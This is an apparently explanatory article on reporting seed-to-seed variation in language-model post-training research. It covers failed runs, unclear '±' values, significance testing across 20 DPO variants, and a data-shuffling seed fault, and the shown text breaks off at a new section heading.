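Publishing failed runs is still not standard practice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a run in which accuracy and the reward for correct formatting both fell to zero. This was reinforcement learning on factual questions, not preference learning. The researchers repeated the run with the same seeds and used the second attempt, which didn't collapse, for their results. They disclosed this and plotted the failed attempt, so readers know that the method can collapse, but the results don't reflect that risk. If 20% of runs collapse and researchers repeat each collapsed run once, only 4% of the reported runs will have collapsed, and the share of three-run arms that contain a collapse falls from 49% to 12%.

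Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They applied GRPO to mathematics problems, starting from intermediate pretraining checkpoints of a 1B model. Some seeds failed to improve at all from some of the earliest checkpoints, and the main results include only runs with "non-trivial performance". At the earliest successful checkpoint, accuracy on grade-school problems rose from about 2% to 18%. This shows that reinforcement learning can work that early, but someone planning a single run would also need to know how often it does.

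Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, studied training in which the reward model is repeatedly retrained on the language model's latest responses. They argue that this can reinforce the reward model's errors, and they propose a correction. On 817 prompts, a model trained with the correction won 440 comparisons against a model trained the standard way, lost 256 and tied 121, giving p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹². Although this p-value is very small, the test counts prompts and not training runs, so it can't show whether new seeds would give the same result. Gauthier and colleagues did check several seeds in a small simulated network, where runs need far less compute.

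### What the "±" covers in S2T-RLHF

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present training stability as a result in itself. They argue that a single reward for the whole response makes PPO unstable, and they propose dividing it among the response's sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. To test this, they trained Gemma-2-9B with plain RLHF, with their full method, and with two partial versions that adjust only sentence rewards or only token rewards. An appendix reports four stability measures, aggregated over three seeds, for an early window (steps 0 to 1,000) and a late one (steps 5,000 to 6,000). Lower values are supposed to be better.

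| Measure | RLHF, early | S2T, early | RLHF, late | S2T, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of reward scores within a batch | 0.107 ± 0.340 | 0.248 ± 0.366 | 0.241 ± 0.332 | 0.455 ± 0.424 |
| KL from the starting model | 0.0041 ± 0.0025 | 0.0042 ± 0.0014 | 0.0052 ± 0.0014 | 0.0084 ± 0.0029 |
| Absolute change in the PPO objective between checkpoints | 0.0113 ± 0.0337 | 0.0010 ± 0.0130 | 0.0111 ± 0.0256 | 0.0072 ± 0.0136 |
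| Variance of entropy over time | 3.12 ± 1.79 | 2.85 ± 1.75 | 2.95 ± 1.80 | 2.85 ± 1.91 |

Chen and colleagues don't define the "±", and for some entries it can't be the SD between the three seeds, though a reader would naturally take it for that. None of these measures can be negative, and three non-negative numbers with mean m are most spread out when two are zero and the third is 3m. The deviations are then −m, −m and 2m, and their squares add up to 6m². Dividing by 2 and taking the square root gives an SD of √3 × m, so the SD of three seeds can be at most 1.73 times the mean. Plain RLHF's early reward variance is given as 0.107 ± 0.340, and 0.340 is 3.2 times the mean.

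Nine of the 32 entries in the full tables exceed this limit, including all eight for the change in the PPO objective. The most extreme is 0.00132 ± 0.02201, for the sentence-only version, a ratio of 16.7. The limit for n values is √n, so a ratio that high requires about 280 values. The "±" most likely describes variation between training steps, perhaps pooled across seeds. If so, it shows how much a measure varied during training, not whether another seed would give a similar result.

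S2T-RLHF has the smallest average change in the objective in both windows, which offers some support for the claim of smoother training. Chen and colleagues describe the reduction as an order of magnitude across both windows, but it is that large only in the early window, where the change is 11 times smaller than under plain RLHF. In the late window, the change is 35% smaller.

Even the early figure is hard to interpret. If the column averages absolute changes, nearly all steps hardly moved the objective and a few moved it a lot. The code may instead have averaged signed changes, so that rises and falls cancelled out. In that case the "±" would measure oscillation and the mean wouldn't. The "±" is also lowest for S2T-RLHF, 2.6 times lower than for plain RLHF early on and 1.9 times lower later. Under either interpretation, the objective was smoother in the S2T-RLHF runs, though perhaps by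 much less than a factor of ten.

The evidence on drift is weaker. In the late window, S2T-RLHF's KL is 7% below the token-only version's but 60% above plain RLHF's. In the representative runs plotted in the main text, however, S2T-RLHF drifts furthest of the four methods. Because the 7% gap reverses in those runs, interpreting it requires a measure of seed-to-seed variation, which the tables lack. Reward variance is about twice as high under S2T-RLHF as under plain RLHF in both windows. Chen and colleagues label this measure "lower is better" but explain that it reflects the spread of the reward model's scores, not the stability of the updates. Entropy varies least under S2T-RLHF in the early window, but it varies less under both partial versions in the late one.

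In separate comparisons with two other combinations of language model and reward model, GPT-4o-mini preferred S2T-RLHF to plain RLHF by 58.1% to 28.4% and by 56.8% to 29.8%. This is evidence that the method improves responses, but not that it makes training less likely to collapse.

The most direct evidence on collapse comes from a test at a higher learning rate. Two rival methods that assign rewards to individual tokens, ABC and SCAR, drifted away from the starting model while their training reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run. S2T-RLHF avoided this. Unlike in the summarization runs, the failure was visible in the reward. But Chen and colleagues present this as one illustrative run, so we can't tell whether ABC and SCAR usually fail at that learning rate or had an unlucky seed.

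## Twenty DPO variants trained with five seeds each

Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of DPO that change its loss, the formula that training minimizes. In March 2026, Xiaoyi Li compared 19 of them with the original using oxRL, Li's open-source training framework. Li found no variant significantly better than DPO and advised researchers to work on something other than the loss. Five seeds per variant is more than the usual three, but still too few to support such a strong conclusion.

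### One hundred runs

Every run started from an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained for three passes over a set of synthetic preference pairs for grade-school mathematics. Li then tested each model on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, on which the starting model scored about 31%. The 100 runs took about 30 hours in total on one graphics processor, or $90 at Li's price of $3 an hour.

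| Variant | Difference from DPO's method | Accuracy, mean ± SD | Gap to DPO (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Compares log-odds, with no frozen reference model | 53.89 ± 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | Penalizes a fall in the chosen response's probability | 53.62 ± 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | Uses a self-play objective | 52.60 ± 1.45 | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | Uses a squared loss | 52.36 ± 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
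| CalDPO | Pulls the implied reward toward a fixed target | 52.16 ± 1.58 | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| DPO | – | 49.76 ± 2.27 | – | – |
| BetaDPO | Adjusts DPO's strength setting, β, during training | 45.75 ± 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | Adds a reward-shaping parameter to SimPO | 41.68 ± 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | Adjusts for length, with no reference model | 38.23 ± 2.12 | −11.54 | < 0.0001 |

The "±" denotes a sample SD, since Li's p-values can be reproduced from these numbers only if it does. In the full table, eleven variants scored above DPO and eight below. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO by Li's threshold, and it scored worse.

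AlphaPO has the largest SD, but readers can't tell from its row whether any run collapsed. Four runs at 44.0 and one at 32.5 would give about 41.68 ± 5.13, and so would five runs spaced evenly from 35.2 to 48.2.

### Why the DPO loss lets both responses lose probability

For a prompt with a chosen response c and a rejected response r, DPO minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))])

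Here π is a response's probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the frozen starting model. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the Bradley-Terry curve from RLHF, and β sets how much a change in probability counts. Li used β = 0.1 for DPO.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so it can fall when the chosen response becomes more probable or when the rejected one becomes less probable. It can also fall when both lose probability, as long as the rejected response loses proportionally more. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, illustrate the problem with starting probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. From there, two possible updates compare as follows:

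| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.640 |
| Both fall | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.616 |

The last row has the lowest loss, even though the model gives the chosen response half as often as before. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the logarithm, whose slope at probability π is 1/π. At the start, lowering the rejected response's probability by 0.01 changes the gap about four times as much as raising the chosen response's probability by 0.01, and the imbalance grows as the rejected response becomes less likely.

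Similarity between the responses makes the problem worse, because an update that suppresses one also tends to suppress the other. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. Displacement is harmless when the probability moves to a rewording of the chosen answer, but in a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

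Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained a 410-million-parameter model with DPO and found that the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.90 on average, which makes a typical one about 150,000 times less probable. The log-probability of rejected responses fell by 26.35, so the gap between them still widened by 14.45 and training looked successful by DPO's own measure. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the ratio moves in the right direction, doesn't reveal the drop in chosen responses' probability either.

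The loss allows this failure with any seed but doesn't guarantee it. Runs with different data orders could therefore drift by different amounts, but we can't tell from Li's accuracy scores whether they did.

### Bad losses with good scores

Li describes three variants as training pathologically. SPPO's loss climbed to 84, CalDPO's final losses were between 10 and 45, and BetaDPO was extremely unstable. SPPO still came third and CalDPO fifth, both with smaller standard deviations than DPO, despite losses far above DPO's starting loss of 0.69.

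One likely reason is that the variants measure loss on different scales. CalDPO, for example, adds a term for the distance between the implied reward and its target, and that term can be large while the model still answers well. BetaDPO did score poorly and had the second-largest SD. AlphaPO had the largest SD but wasn't on Li's list of pathological variants.

Alarming losses came with above-average accuracy here, whereas high rewards masked two failures in the PPO summarization runs. Discarding runs because of their loss would have removed two of the five best variants, so a threshold for collapse should use the test score.

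### Welch's test on the ORPO result

Welch's t-test, which allows the arms to have different spreads, suits this comparison because ORPO's SD is about a quarter of DPO's.

- Each squared SD is divided by the number of runs, which gives 0.60² ÷ 5 = 0.07 for ORPO and 2.27² ÷ 5 = 1.03 for DPO.
- The standard error of the difference is √(0.07 + 1.03) = 1.05 points.
- The t-value is 4.12 ÷ 1.05 = 3.9.
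- The degrees of freedom, which determine how large t has to be, are (0.07 + 1.03)² ÷ (0.07²/4 + 1.03²/4) = 4.6.

Welch's test gives p = 0.013. An ordinary t-test would use 8 degrees of freedom and give p = 0.004. Welch's p-value is larger because almost all the uncertainty comes from DPO's five runs, which are too few to estimate a spread reliably. The 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead runs from 1.3 to 6.9 points.

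A collapsed run in the DPO baseline can't explain most of that lead. If a single bad run had caused all of DPO's spread, it would have lowered DPO's mean by 2.27 ÷ √5 = 1.0 point, leaving three points unexplained. ORPO's small SD is weaker evidence that ORPO is stable. With five runs, the 95% interval for the true SD runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the sample SD, so ORPO's could be as high as 1.7 and DPO's as low as 1.4. Five runs without a collapse also can't rule out a collapse rate as high as 45%.

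Welch's test is also the best of the common options for so few runs, according to simulations by Colas and colleagues. They drew scores from bell-shaped, skewed and two-cluster distributions with equal true averages and counted how often each test reported a difference. Bootstrap tests gave far too many false alarms with small samples, and they advise against using them with fewer than 50 runs per arm, or permutation tests with fewer than ten. Rank tests, often recommended for scores that don't follow a bell curve, gave false alarms more than 10% of the time when the scores in both arms formed two clusters and one arm had twice the spread of the other.

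Welch's test also had problems. Its false alarm rate could approach 10% instead of 5% when one arm was skewed, regardless of the number of runs. The rate was also too high when one arm had two clusters and fewer than ten runs. Occasional collapses can skew an arm or split it into two clusters. Colas and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter threshold, such as 1%, when the distribution is in doubt. ORPO's p-value of 0.013 narrowly fails to meet the 1% threshold, even before correcting for the other 18 variants.

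### Nineteen comparisons with one baseline

A 5% threshold limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in one test. With four independent tests of methods that make no difference, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19%. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* (Wason, Stecher and Mander, 2014) illustrates this for clinical trials. With 19 tests, the chance is 62%. Half of all false alarms make the new method look better, so the chance that at least one method falsely appears better is 38%.

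The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 ÷ 19 = 0.0026. This limits the chance of one or more false positives across all 19 tests to at most 5%. ORPO's p-value is five times the corrected threshold. With the same SDs, ORPO would have needed a lead of about 6.2 points to meet it. A rank test could not have met it, because with five runs per arm its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 ÷ 252 = 0.008.

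The figures of 62% and 38% assume independent tests, but Li compared every variant with the same five DPO runs. When many comparisons share a baseline, fewer experiments contain a false alarm, but the false alarms tend to cluster in the same experiments, as *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials* explains. If all 20 methods were equally good and had the same known spread, the chance of any false alarm would be about 41%, and the chance of a false winner about 20%. But if DPO's five runs happened to average two standard errors too low, each equally good variant would have a 22% chance of beating DPO significantly, and the table would contain about four false winners on average.

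If DPO's mean is one standard error too low, ORPO's and DPOP's leads over DPO are both overstated by a point. The two leads therefore support each other less than leads from two separate experiments would.

Statisticians disagree about whether a shared baseline requires a correction. Wason and colleagues describe one view, that distinct treatments are separate questions and need no more correction than separate trials. By that reasoning, a team that had planned to test only ORPO could use p = 0.013 without correction, but a reader who picks ORPO because it came first out of 19 can't.

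Bonferroni is also strict, and Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calls it arguably too harsh. He generally prefers the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false results among the significant ones. The method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with k/19 of the chosen limit. With a limit of 5%, only SimPO passes, as before. With a limit of 10%, four variants pass, because AlphaPO's p-value of 0.0204, at rank 4, is just under its threshold of 0.0211, and every smaller p-value passes with it. ORPO and DPOP then count as real improvements. Whether Li's study has a winner therefore depends partly on how strict a standard the reader applies.

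### What five seeds can detect

Li states that five seeds give 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, for differences of at least one point, or d ≥ 0.8, where d is the difference divided by the SD between runs. Neither the one-point claim nor the d ≥ 0.8 claim is correct. The two thresholds also differ for most of the methods, because one point equals 0.8 SDs only if the SD is 1.25, and 18 of the 20 methods had a larger SD. DPO's SD was 2.27, so one point is a d of 0.44.

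The power is also much lower than 80%. The following figures are for an ordinary t-test with five runs per arm and an SD of 2.27 in both:

| True difference (points) | d | Power at the 5% threshold | Power after Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.44 | 9% | under 1% |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 20% | about 2% |
| 4.5 | 2.0 | 79% | about 25% |
| 7.7 | 3.4 | over 99% | 80% |

Colas and colleagues simulated Welch's test and found much the same. With five runs per arm, it detected a difference of half an SD 9% of the time, one SD 27% and two SDs 77%. The formula applied earlier to the Greek runs gives about 25 runs per arm for 80% power at d = 0.8, or 47 with Li's correction.

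If ORPO's true advantage were the 4.1 points observed, a repeat of Li's experiment would pass the corrected threshold only about one time in five. ORPO would therefore probably fail the test whether or not the gain is real. A confidence interval with the same correction runs from about −2 to +10 points, so the data are compatible with ORPO being slightly worse than DPO or much better.

Hinge, the variant closest to DPO, uses a different loss curve and scored 0.11 points higher, but its uncorrected 95% interval extends about 3.4 points in both directions, so even Hinge wasn't shown to be equivalent to DPO. Li found no significant winner under the Bonferroni correction, but that doesn't establish that none of the variants improves on DPO.

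Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. With five runs per arm, a gap must be at least 1.46 times the observed SD to pass the 5% threshold. A true gain of one SD can therefore pass only when chance makes it look almost 50% larger. In Colquhoun's simulations, a true difference of 1 averaged 1.14 among the significant results. The exaggeration was smaller there because 16 observations per group gave 78% power. ORPO's lead is the largest of 19, so it would probably shrink in a repeat.

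### How much the loss function matters

Li uses effect sizes as well as p-values to argue that the loss matters little. Across the whole study, model size changed GSM8K accuracy by about 50 points, the general type of training by about 10, and training on the model's own fresh answers instead of a fixed dataset by about 9. Li puts the effect of the loss at about one point. The choice of algorithm mattered mainly on GSM8K, the task used for training, where the best and worst algorithms differed by 19.3 points. The gap was only about half a point on harder mathematics problems and on general reasoning benchmarks. Li compares this with generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. Lucic and colleagues found in 2018 that most proposed variants of these networks didn't beat the original under controlled conditions.

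The ordering of these factors is plausible, and plain DPO is a reasonable default when no variant has a proven advantage. But one point is too low an estimate for the effect of the loss. An analysis of variance can show this because it tests all the arms at once instead of comparing each with DPO. Even without the two worst variants, AlphaPO and SimPO, the 18 remaining means have an SD of 2.4 points. If all 18 methods were equally good, differences between seeds would produce an SD of about 1.1. The ratio of the two variances is 5.1, which gives a p-value well below 0.001. Subtracting the variance due to seeds leaves true differences between methods with an SD of about 2.2 points.

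The p-value is approximate because the arms have unequal spreads. The calculation also assumes that changing the seed varied every run as intended, which a fault in Li's code partly prevented. The p-value doesn't identify the better methods, but it does contradict the idea that the variants are interchangeable apart from a few bad ones. DPO is near the middle of the 18, so unless its mean came out low by chance, some variants are probably better than DPO and some worse.

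Li grouped the variants by type of modification and found no group that consistently won, but grouping them by how they treat the chosen response is more suggestive. Four of Li's six best variants seem to help keep that response probable. DPOP penalizes a fall in its probability, and CPO, which came sixth, adds a term that trains directly on it. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiment, IPO cut the fall in the chosen response's log-probability from 11.90 to 0.95, and CalDPO turned it into a rise of 1.03. Keeping the chosen response probable could well help on mathematics, where it is presumably a correct solution. But this grouping was made after seeing the scores, so it is a hypothesis that needs new runs. Cho and colleagues also argue that DPOP's penalty doesn't fully solve the problem, since its loss can still be minimized by driving the rejected response's probability to zero.

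Some new runs are consistent with this. After repairing the seeding fault, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each, and the worst IPO run beat the best DPO run by 2.4 points. A similar check on ORPO, with thirteen new runs each of ORPO and DPO, would have a 90% chance of detecting a three-point gain in a single planned test. At the average speed of Li's runs, it would cost less than $25. The 20-variant table can therefore be used as a screening experiment to select candidates for a proper comparison.

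Any result would still apply only to a narrow range of conditions, because Li used one model family, synthetic preference pairs and each method's default settings. SimPO's last place may therefore reflect unsuitable settings as much as a weak method.

The ranking also changed with model size. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first among the five methods that Li trained on fixed datasets, scoring 85.8% to DPO's 83.9% when answers had to follow a set format. When Li extracted answers more flexibly, SimPO fell to fourth with 81.0%, and DPO led with 85.0%. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO was last of the five under both scoring rules.

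## Training runs whose seeds changed less than reported

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained the 1.5B model with DPO under seeds 42, 123 and 456. Before the seeding was fixed, all three runs answered 675 of 1,319 GSM8K questions correctly (51.18%). If separate runs varied with a standard deviation of even ten questions, three runs would get the same score only about once in 1,000 tries. The code had not passed the seed to the component that orders the training data, so Li had trained the same model three times.

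### How the seed got lost

Li's framework, oxRL, leaves the shuffling to DistributedSampler, a component of the PyTorch library that divides a dataset among graphics processors. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data.distributed* shows what it does:

1. At the start of each pass through the data, the sampler creates its own random number generator. It seeds the generator with the sampler's seed plus the number of the pass, counting from zero.
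2. The generator shuffles the list of training examples.
3. Each processor takes its share of the shuffled list.

The sampler's seed defaults to a fixed number, 0, possibly because all processors need the same seed to keep their shares of the data from overlapping. The sampler uses its own generator, so setting a seed elsewhere in the program doesn't change the order of the data. oxRL accepted a seed from the user but didn't pass it to the sampler, so every run shuffled the data the same way.

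Li's DPO runs at this size updated only existing weights, so the seed could change only the data order. In many pipelines, other random choices would still have differed between runs. Li's reinforcement learning runs also sample responses, and scored 57.47, 57.92 and 58.61.

Li found the fault only after the main experiments and at one point calls it a PyTorch bug, but PyTorch documents the default, so the mistake was in oxRL. The sampler alone doesn't explain why the scores also didn't change with the seed at 7 billion parameters, where Li trained adapters. Presumably the seed didn't affect the adapters' initial values either. IPO on the 0.5B model scored 34.65% under two seeds but 34.19% under the third, a difference of six questions, so something besides the seed could occasionally change a result.

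### What the repaired runs showed

After the repair, Li retrained five methods at 1.5B parameters, including plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

| Method | Before the repair | After the repair, seeds 42, 123, 456 | Mean | SD as printed | Sample SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 54.36 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
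| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 | 52.24 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 | 51.15 | 1.77 | 2.17 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 49.08 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 38.67 | 1.78 | 2.18 |

The ranking of the methods stayed the same after the repair, as Li points out, but the gaps between them changed. The old DPO and SimPO scores were higher than those of any repaired run of the same method. Before the repair, IPO, KTO and DPO scored within 1.2 points of each other, and Li cites this narrow range as a reason to expect that changes to the loss matter little. After the repair, the range was 3.2 points. The three original DPO runs had all used the same favourable data order, which made the result look certain.

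Significance tests also fail when the SD is zero. With the old scores, IPO led DPO by 1.2 points and both methods had an SD of zero, so the t-value would have been infinite even though there was only one run per method.

### Three figures for DPO

Li's paper contains three results for DPO on the same model and benchmark. The last column shows how many runs per arm are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, using the earlier formula.

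| Experiment | Mean | Sample SD | 95% interval for the true SD | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three seeds, before the repair | 51.18 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Three seeds, after the repair | 49.08 | 0.75 | 0.4 to 4.7 | 9 |
| Five seeds, variant study | 49.76 | 2.27 | 1.4 to 6.5 | 81 |

A researcher planning a follow-up could therefore choose 9 or 81 runs per arm, depending on which set of runs they used as the pilot. The old score of 51.18 looks extreme compared with the repaired runs, at 2.8 SDs above their mean, but it is unremarkable in the variant study, at only 0.6 SDs above the mean.

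The two nonzero SDs are compatible, even though they differ by a factor of three. If the true SD were 2.27, three runs would still give 0.75 or less about 10% of the time. For KTO and SimPO, the three-run SDs of 2.17 and 2.18 were close to the five-run values of 2.11 and 2.12. So three runs sometimes estimate the spread well, but we can't tell when from the three scores alone. Li calls IPO the most stable method because it had the lowest SD, but that conclusion is no more reliable than the SD of 0.75 for DPO.

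The five-seed figure is also hard to reconcile with the training losses. Li reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended training with identical losses under all five seeds, and attributes this to the sampler fault. Yet every variant's accuracy varied across seeds, with an SD of at least 0.60 points, or eight questions. Identical training should produce identical weights. Answer sampling can't account for the variation either, because the tested models always chose the most probable next token. Rounding differences during testing might change a few answers, but the same test had given 51.18% three times in a row.

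One possible explanation is that the scores and the losses came from different sets of runs. For the four methods that appear in both experiments, the averages in the variant study are within 0.7 points of the repaired averages. SimPO scored 38.23 there, close to the repaired 38.67 and far from the old 43.44. This suggests that the seeds took effect in the runs that produced the scores, but Li doesn't resolve the discrepancy or list the 12 variants. The origin of the SDs used to calculate the p-values behind the ranking of the 20 variants therefore remains uncertain.

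### One symbol, two formulas

The table of repaired runs has two SD columns because Li's printed values for those runs are population SDs. The two SDs differ most at 3 billion parameters, where Li had only two DPO runs, 16.45 and 12.43. Each is 2.01 points from their mean of 14.44, so the squared deviations add up to 8.08.

- Dividing by 2 gives a variance of 4.04 and a population SD of 2.01, the value Li prints.
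- Dividing by 1 gives a variance of 8.08 and a sample SD of 2.84.

For the three reinforcement learning runs, however, Li's ±0.57 is a sample SD. The population SD would be 0.47. Li's main table therefore makes the spreads look about equal, at 58.00 ± 0.57 for reinforcement learning and 54.36 ± 0.59 for supervised fine-tuning, when the sample SDs are 0.57 and 0.72. Treating population SDs as sample SDs in a t-test inflates the t-value by 22% with three runs per arm and by 41% with two.

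Li compares the SD of 2.01 at 3B with the 0.61 at 1.5B and suggests that training may become less stable as models grow. Two runs are too few to support this, since their 95% interval for the true SD extends from 1.3 to 91 points. Their sample SD of 2.84 is also not far from the variant study's 2.27 at 1.5B. The seed-42 run at 3B scored 16.45 both before and after the repair. Either Li reused the old run or, less likely, two different data orders gave exactly the same score.

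### Seeds that change only part of a run

An SD of zero is easy to notice, but when a seed changes only some of the random choices, the SD looks normal. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) describes such a case with models trained on images and text. The seed set the initial weights, but all three runs in each group read their 665,000 examples in the same order. The researchers disclose this and call their SDs of 0.001 to 0.011 a lower bound. They also argue that these SDs are about as large as one would expect from a normal set of seeds, which is true but doesn't show that varying the order would have added little.

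Measurements from pretraining suggest that the missing part may be small. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five training runs in each of three conditions. The SD of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the two sources had acted independently, their variances would have added, giving an SD of 0.0105. Apparently either source alone is enough to make runs diverge, and adding the other changes little. But five runs per condition give only rough estimates, and pretraining, unlike DPO, starts from random weights. In Li's DPO runs, the data order was the only source of variation, so keeping it fixed removed all the variation.

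Varying only some of the randomness between seeds can still affect a conclusion. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), the DPO script used the same data order for every seed. When the researchers also varied the order, a secondary result changed. The main finding, that supervised fine-tuning and DPO leave clearly different traces inside a model, did not.

### Reseeding every stage or only the last

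Preference learning usually follows supervised fine-tuning, so researchers must decide which stages to rerun for each seed. If they rerun every stage, the variance between runs is the variance caused by different starting checkpoints (models saved from the earlier stages) plus the average variance that the last stage adds. If they reseed only the last stage from a shared checkpoint, they measure only the variance that stage adds from that checkpoint.

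The shared-checkpoint design takes less compute, and it suits a developer who has a fixed model and wants to know how much the result of one more stage will vary. It can't measure how reliable the whole recipe is, because researchers who reuse one good checkpoint won't see supervised fine-tuning collapse, even if it occasionally does.

The three accuracies from *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* that illustrated the "±" calculations come from runs of the last training stage that all started from the same checkpoint. That checkpoint scored 69.9%, the highest of four independent runs of the earlier stages. The other three scored 66.5%, 67.0% and 66.5%. Mean accuracy after the last stage was 68.0%, which is 1.9 points below the starting checkpoint but slightly above the four-run average of 67.5%.

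Changing the seed only in the last stage can also understate the spread. The last stage has an SD of 1.0 points, and the earlier stages have an SD of 1.6. If the last stage fully preserved the earlier differences, repeating the whole pipeline would give an SD of √(1.0² + 1.6²) = 1.9 points, almost twice the last stage's SD. The researchers state that their last-stage SD doesn't cover the full pipeline.

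Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, reran every training stage for each seed. They trained models on survey answers that mixed Democratic and Republican majority opinions in eleven proportions, then measured how often the models sided with the Democratic majority, on a scale from 0 to 1. The seed controlled the data order, the adapters' initial values and the sampling in GRPO, and each later stage started from the checkpoint with the same seed. They calculated the sample SD over three seeds for each proportion, then took the root mean square of the eleven SDs.

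| Training path | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

With a single three-run SD, the 95% interval for the true SD is 0.52 to 6.3 times the calculated value. Combining eleven independent three-run SDs would narrow it to 0.77 to 1.4 times. These eleven aren't independent, because they share seeds and earlier checkpoints, so the real interval for the combined SD is wider than 0.77 to 1.4 times.

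Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO generally reduces sensitivity to the seed. On all three base models, SFT followed by DPO produced less variation than SFT alone, despite the extra stage. A later stage can therefore shrink the differences left by earlier stages, so the 1.9 points calculated above could be too high. But the path in the last row of the table also ends in DPO, and it has the highest variability of all on two of the three models. If the preceding GRPO stage caused this, reseeding only DPO from one checkpoint would have hidden it. The study also measured a political leaning, not accuracy, so the result doesn't show that DPO runs are less likely to collapse.

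Even a single training stage can use several seeds. verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, the documentation of a reinforcement learning library, lists separate seeds for generating responses and for the reward model, both 42 by default. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that its reinforcement learning runs all started from the same supervised model, whatever their seed, and that one method had a second random number generator that stayed at seed 0.

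### Checking that a seed took effect

The most direct check is to record which examples appear in the first few batches. These lists should differ between seeds, and anything meant to stay fixed should match. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) automates the check for matches by storing a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the starting files, with every run. All five seeds in one experiment had the same hash, which confirmed that they had started from the same state.

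Comparing training losses between runs is a quick way to check whether the seed changed anything. DPO's first loss is no use for this because it is always 0.693, since the model is still identical to its frozen copy. If the losses still match to the last digit hundreds of steps later, the seed may not have changed anything. If they differ, something varied, but not necessarily the data order, because different initial adapter values also change the losses.

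Matching test scores don't prove a fault either, because runs with different seeds can get the same score by chance. *CaveBench* (2026) reports training a model with SimPO under two seeds. Both runs scored 57.2% overall, but they scored 57.0% and 55.0% on questions involving four events. Comparing the answers question by question shows whether matching scores are a coincidence like this or come from two copies of one model.

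Repeating a run with the same seed shows how much of the variation comes from sources other than the seed. In *LODESTAR* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to improve how a model selects answers, a repeat with the same seed changed the score by 0.0010, while the standard deviation across three seeds was 0.0054. One repeat is a small sample, but if it had changed the score as much as a new seed did, the standard deviation would have been weak evidence of the seed's effect.

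Runs with nearby seeds can also share data orders. PyTorch's sampler adds the pass number to the seed, so a run with seed 0 uses the same data order in its second pass as a run with seed 1 uses in its first. The runs' weights differ by then, so the results aren't identical, but widely spaced seeds such as Li's 42, 123 and 456 avoid the overlap.

Outsiders can sometimes check the seeds of published models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examined the earliest checkpoints of three released models that were supposed to differ from a fourth in their initial weights, and found that all four had started from the same weights. Later checkpoints also show this, because some rows of the model's embedding table correspond to no real token. Training only shrinks these rows, so they still point in their original direction at the end.

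## Distillation methods whose ranking depends on how collapsed runs are counted

Even when every seed takes effect, the ranking in a results table can depend on how researchers count the collapsed runs. *Below the Noise Floor* (Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque, 2026) compares eight ways of training a small model and reports the score of every run, so readers can recalculate the ranking. The study is about distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", so, as with the Greek fine-tuning runs, only the arithmetic carries over to preference learning.

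### Eight methods and 35 runs

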